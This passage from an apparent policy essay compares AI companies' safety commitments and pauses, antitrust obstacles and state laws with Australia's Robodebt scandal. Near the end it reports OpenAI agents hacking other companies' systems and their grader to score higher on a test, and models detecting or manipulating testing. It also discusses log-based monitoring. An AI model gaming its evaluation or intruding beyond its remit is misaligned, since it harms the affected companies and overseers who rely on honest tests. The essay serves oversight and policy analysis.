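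Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The Decoder noted that the clause came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the whole framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it left the required level of assurance unclear.

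The clause has a sensible rationale. If a competitor already sells a model that will help anyone build a weapon, OpenAI protects few people by withholding a similar one. The duty to announce an adjustment is also valuable, since officials dropped the legal warning about Robodebt from the Cabinet papers without telling ministers.

However, the clause could let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model whose safeguards rate 4. OpenAI could cut its own to 5 and still be more protective. Any other company with the same clause could do the same. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would make the assessment itself, and each reduction adds little risk when a worse product is already on sale.

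### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards to models that reached given levels of capability. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced a roadmap of public, nonbinding safety goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models.

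Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The government had shown little interest in regulating AI safety. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections for later models, since the research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest level of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) was not currently achievable.

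Anthropic gave competition as another reason, arguing that if one company stopped while less careful ones continued, those companies would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement that Firstpost quoted, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

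*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any protections it already had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

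Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but they don't require a company to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and treated uncertainty as a reason to stop, much as it had already added safeguards whenever it could not tell whether a model had crossed a line. The argument about competitors is harder to answer, but it is an argument against any promise that would make the company fall behind them, which is when a promise to pause is most useful. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but a stop condition is meant to bind the organisation in this way.

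Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, still commits the company to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against careless companies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

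The definition of "highly capable" leaves Anthropic considerable room for judgement. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the term had been difficult to define precisely.

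After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News, its researchers thought AI was much of the reason. The estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy uses a different baseline and a broader measure of capability. An outsider could reasonably conclude that it has, but the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic.

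The new policy is better than the old one in some ways. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies create, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The trust helps choose the board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. Human Services had no comparable safeguards when Golightly was deciding whether to seek legal advice.

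### A delay that nobody forced

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic did postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment, which means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

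This is a counterexample to the welfare cases, because Anthropic delayed training its next model before anyone had shown that the model would do harm. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to work such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it paused model launches and gave outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

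The six-week delay to pretraining may do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was a slight underestimate. The figure comes from a model of how AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has been able to check against events. It also does not measure how much safer the next model will be after six weeks of extra work.

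Amodei announced a second measure that could matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimated that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

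Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least initially. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would gain about four months. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

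Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay harms Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not very worried about the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

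The delay also doesn't show that Anthropic has a robust safeguard, because the company's leader wanted the delay. Anthropic's policy gave nobody outside the company the power to impose it, and nobody could stop Anthropic from ending it early.

OpenAI paused training too, after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

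### The suit against slowing down together

A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its competitors. They could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that difficult because it restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they offer. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

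Six days after that essay came out, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that much of their case rests on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow development when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They also cite the employees' July statement. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

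*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies choosing "collective restraint" over individual responsibility. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The suit does not establish that any agreement existed or that one would have been illegal, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public support for a joint slowdown.

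The Trump administration has been reluctant to give AI companies the broad exemption from antitrust law that they requested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning protecting established companies from new competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

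That suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies' profits. But antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than the companies suggest. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Sharing test methods is much safer legally than agreeing on when to train the next model. A law that sets the same waiting period for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything.

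### Three state laws

Three states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

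New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

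| Check | Start | Can it act without the company's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| California: state enforcement | January 2026 | Yes, by seeking fines |
| California: protected whistleblowers | January 2026 | Yes, but they can only report |
| New York: state enforcement | January 2027 | Yes, by seeking fines |
| Illinois: independent audit | 2028 | Yes, since the law requires it |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | 2026 | No |
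| Anthropic: outside reviewers of Risk Reports | 2026 | No, but they can publish criticism |

These laws improve on voluntary promises. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own published framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state may not be able to enforce the policy's commitments to delay.

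The fines are small, and publicity will probably worry companies more. A first violation in New York can cost up to US$1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Neither the California nor the New York law gives the state a general power to halt a training run or a release, so their main effect is to reveal evidence that others could act on.

The reporting rules would also not have covered the GPT-4o update. California's definition of a critical safety incident concerns catastrophic risks and deaths or injuries from a loss of control, so it does not include a model that flatters people. The law would probably not have protected the testers who felt uneasy about the update either.

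Amodei has proposed stronger federal rules, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators at every leading company, and a government power to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of measuring these risks is poor. He would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

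### Where the comparison breaks down

Income averaging was unlawful, and anyone with payslips could count its mistakes, so Human Services could have learned within weeks how many of its debts were wrong. The worst risks from advanced AI have not yet happened, so an auditor has no sample of disasters to check. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If each new model carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that the first 50 would cause none. A company that stops over such a risk may never find out whether it needed to.

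This makes a good stop condition harder to write. A developer can still base one on things it can observe, such as a security test that outsiders defeat, an unexplained attempt by a model to escape its test environment, or a tester's unanswered written objection. None of these measures the chance of catastrophe, but each is much easier to verify than a claim that the overall risk is acceptable.

A ministry also has no rival that gains if it stops. If Australia had ended income averaging in 2017, no other department would have taken it up. An AI company's fear of being replaced by a less careful one is more than an excuse. Replying to StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called RogerDearnaley used invented odds to argue that it would be a bad idea for Anthropic to stop alone if the chance of a good outcome is about 80 per cent when Anthropic moves quickly and 60 per cent when another company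 does.

But that argument depends on the gap of 20 percentage points, which is a company's own estimate of how much more careful it is than its rivals. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three have a reason to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related objection to Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. He argues that the leading company also pulls them into a faster race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

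The argument from competition also applies to only some decisions. Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to give evaluators access to its staff, and OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without falling behind. A company that blames its rivals for a missing safeguard should be able to show how much time the safeguard would add.

Unlike the Australian ministers who defended Robodebt, AI leaders often describe the dangers of their own products. Over a thousand employees have asked for help in slowing down. Warnings are therefore more likely to reach chief executives, but a chief executive who understands the risk can still decide to continue.

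A capable model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Robodebt's averaging software treated a debt the same way whether or not an auditor was watching, and although officials misled the Ombudsman about the scheme, the software could not mislead anyone. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. According to Amodei's September essay, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that was grading them.

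Reviewers therefore need evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for signs of trouble. Embedded evaluators could draw random samples from those logs themselves and compare how a model behaved at work with how it behaved in tests. A model that expects someone to read the logs might behave well at work too, but it would have to keep this up for months. To continue these checks during a disagreement with the company, the evaluators would need a legal right to the logs.
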